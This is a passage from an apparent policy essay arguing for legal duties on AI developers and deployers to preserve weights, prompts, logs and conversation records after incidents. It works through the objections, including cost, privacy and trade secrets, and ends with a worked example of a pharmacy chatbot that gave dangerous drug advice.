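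This is a good reason not to demand a re-test after every incident. That reason is weaker when the cause lies in the weights, where there is no faulty line of code to read, or when people disagree about whether a failure was a rare accident. The decision to keep a copy has to be made by the day of a patch, when those disputes are hard to predict.

### Whether companies already keep copies

Developers have their own reasons to save old models, which they need for research and to reverse bad updates, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models. A legal duty might therefore add paperwork without saving anything that would otherwise be lost.

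Developers may already keep most of their major releases. They are less likely to keep a version they withdrew after a few days, or the prompt, route and stored memory behind one reply. Outsiders also can't tell what most developers keep. A duty to preserve these materials is needed for developers that don't already keep everything. For those that do, it would add little burden and would assure others that the evidence exists.

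### Who gains from missing evidence

A company whose system failed often has a reason to prefer that nobody measures the failure rate. But losing the evidence can also hurt the company, because its engineers need the faulty system to find the cause and its lawyers may want to show that the failure was rare. Economists have a more general argument against the need for a requirement to preserve evidence. If companies with good evidence always present it, everyone will suspect the ones that don't, so even companies with fairly poor evidence will choose to disclose it.

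This argument fails when evidence often disappears for innocent reasons. Suppose that half of the systems under investigation failed often and half failed rarely. Routine deletion destroys the evidence in 40% of cases in both groups, and companies deliberately lose it in another 10% of the cases where the system failed often. When evidence is missing, the probability that the system failed often is

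$$\frac{0.5\times0.50}{0.5\times0.50+0.5\times0.40}\approx56\%$$

That is barely more than the 50% someone would have guessed beforehand. If a preservation duty cut innocent losses to 2% but deterred nobody, so that deliberate losses stayed at 10%, the figure would be 0.12/(0.12 + 0.02), or about 86%, and missing evidence would become suspicious.

A duty to preserve only the records companies already make could worsen the problem, because the cheapest way to comply would be to make fewer. American evidence rules have a similar weakness, since they punish the loss of records but generally don't require anyone to create them. A preservation law would therefore need to list the minimum contents of a log and treat a missing field as a breach.

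Fear of punishment can also discourage reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation reporting rules as a partial answer. These rules provide for both mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identities, and apply a "just culture" principle that generally protects people who report honest mistakes. An AI law could likewise treat a quick report and a complete copy as reasons for leniency, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment.

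### The burden on small companies

Storing weights is cheap for developers (see "Retired models and stored weights"). Most small deployers don't hold any weights, but they would have to keep their prompts, code, inputs and tool records. If a pharmacy's chatbot had 2,000 conversations a day and the full record of each took 20 kilobytes, six months of records would take about 7 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

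Agents can produce much more data. If an agent saves 200 one-megabyte screenshots per task and completes 1,000 tasks a day, six months of records would take 36 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost $720 a month, excluding backups.

The larger cost is the staff time needed to write the logging code, control access, answer deletion requests and check that the records are complete. A company with five employees might reasonably drop its chatbot rather than comply. Developers could reduce this burden by offering a standard logging service that encrypts each customer's records under a key the customer controls.

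Exempting smaller companies would also help, but it could mean losing essential evidence. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would have set different duties for developers of different sizes. Its July text defined a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. That threshold makes sense for a rule about frontier weights, but a rule about logs with the same threshold would exempt the pharmacy, which may hold the only record of a failed prescription lookup. It would be better to base deployers' duties on how much harm the chatbot could do, with simpler requirements for smaller firms.

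### Privacy, theft and trade secrets

The most serious objection to preservation is that some of its harms are irreversible, since a company can't make stolen conversations private again. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can leave logs without the detail needed to trace an incident. Encryption and separate key holders reduce the risk of theft, but they can't stop a government from changing the law to gain access.

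This objection is strong against keeping everyone's conversations for years, but it hardly applies to system prompts and model versions, which normally contain no users' messages. A duty could therefore require keeping every version of the system while extending the usual retention period for only a small share of conversations.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could target a system purely to force its owner to disclose confidential information in the resulting report. They also note that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, citing weak verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. They propose separating the evidence a company stores from the part it discloses. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that identifiable records require a compelling reason and possibly an independent adjudicator's approval.

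Re-testing on the developer's premises suits this approach because only the number of failures has to be published. The developer would still have to let outsiders see some of its methods, as manufacturers do when investigators examine an engine. Competitors shouldn't serve as investigators, and investigators should face penalties for leaks.

The duty would also need the exception for very dangerous weights discussed under "Retired models and stored weights", and an outside party would have to approve each early deletion.

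### A specimen duty

The pharmacy case shows how a duty to preserve could work. On 3 June, the chatbot told a customer on warfarin that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine. Suppose that on 10 June the developer replaced the model with a newer version under the same name. The customer went into hospital on 12 June, and on 20 June her daughter found the chat and reported it to the pharmacy.

By then, the old model had been out of service for ten days, so a duty that began with the report would have been too late. The first part of the duty therefore applies at all times. The developer keeps every set of weights used to serve the public, along with its serving software, for three years after its last use. It also saves the model's replies to a fixed set of test prompts, so that engineers can check a restored copy. With every live reply, the developer sends the pharmacy a number identifying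 the exact configuration and route. The pharmacy keeps dated copies of its prompts, filters and code. Because its chatbot discusses medicines, it also keeps encrypted copies of full inputs and tool records for 180 days.

The second part starts when someone credibly reports a death, hospital treatment or another serious harm, or a security flaw that could expose private data. Anyone can report to either company, without having to prove that the chatbot was responsible. Reports from people matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

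The pharmacy has 24 hours to freeze its records and another 24 to send the developer the request's identifier. The developer would receive the identifier by 22 June, 11 days before its 30-day log expired. If the daughter had found the chat on 20 July, the developer's log would already have expired, but the pharmacy would have had its copy until 30 November.

On 21 June, the pharmacy wants to change the system prompt and make failed lookups produce a clear warning. Before installing the patch, it copies the old prompt, the code that builds each request, the filters, and the customer's full input and tool record. This should take minutes, but if it took longer, the pharmacy could switch off medical answers at once and finish copying before changing anything else. The developer only has to mark the stored model so that nobody deletes it. One stored copy can serve every incident involving that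 version.

| Evidence | Who holds it | When they delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, serving software and saved test replies | The developer, offline | Three years after the model's last public use, or when the last hold ends, if later |
| System prompt, filters and code | The pharmacy | On the same schedule as the weights |
| Customer's full input, reply and tool record | The pharmacy, with the key divided between it and an independent trustee | Within 30 days of the end of the hold |
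| Configuration number and route | Both companies | With the customer's record |
| Hashes of the frozen files | The health regulator | Ten years after the report |
| Test plan and failure counts, without the conversation | The investigator | Ten years after the report |

Engineers at both companies may run the old system to find the cause. The regulator may appoint an independent investigator, and the customer may send her own expert. All of them work on an isolated machine on the developer's premises. Anyone who needs to read the conversation must have the customer's consent or a court order.

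Before the official test, the investigator writes down what counts as a failure and how many runs to make. The machine logs every run, including the companies' own. Otherwise, a company could keep testing until it got a result it liked. If the true failure rate were 3%, a batch of 50 runs would have about a 22% chance of showing no failures. After ten batches, the company would have about a 91% chance of having at least one batch without failures to show a judge.

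The regulator can fine either company for losing its part of the evidence, without proving intent. A company that loses the old system also can't use clean runs of the new one to argue that the failure was rare. A small deployer that used the developer's standard logging service correctly would not be liable if that service failed.

The hold ends when any legal claim is over or, if nobody sues, when the time limit for suing has passed. The regulator reviews the hold every year so that an abandoned case doesn't keep the conversation in storage forever. The customer can ask for earlier deletion, and the companies may refuse only while they need the record for a legal claim. When the hold ends, the pharmacy deletes the conversation and the trustee destroys its part of the key. The developer deletes the weights only if no other hold applies to them.
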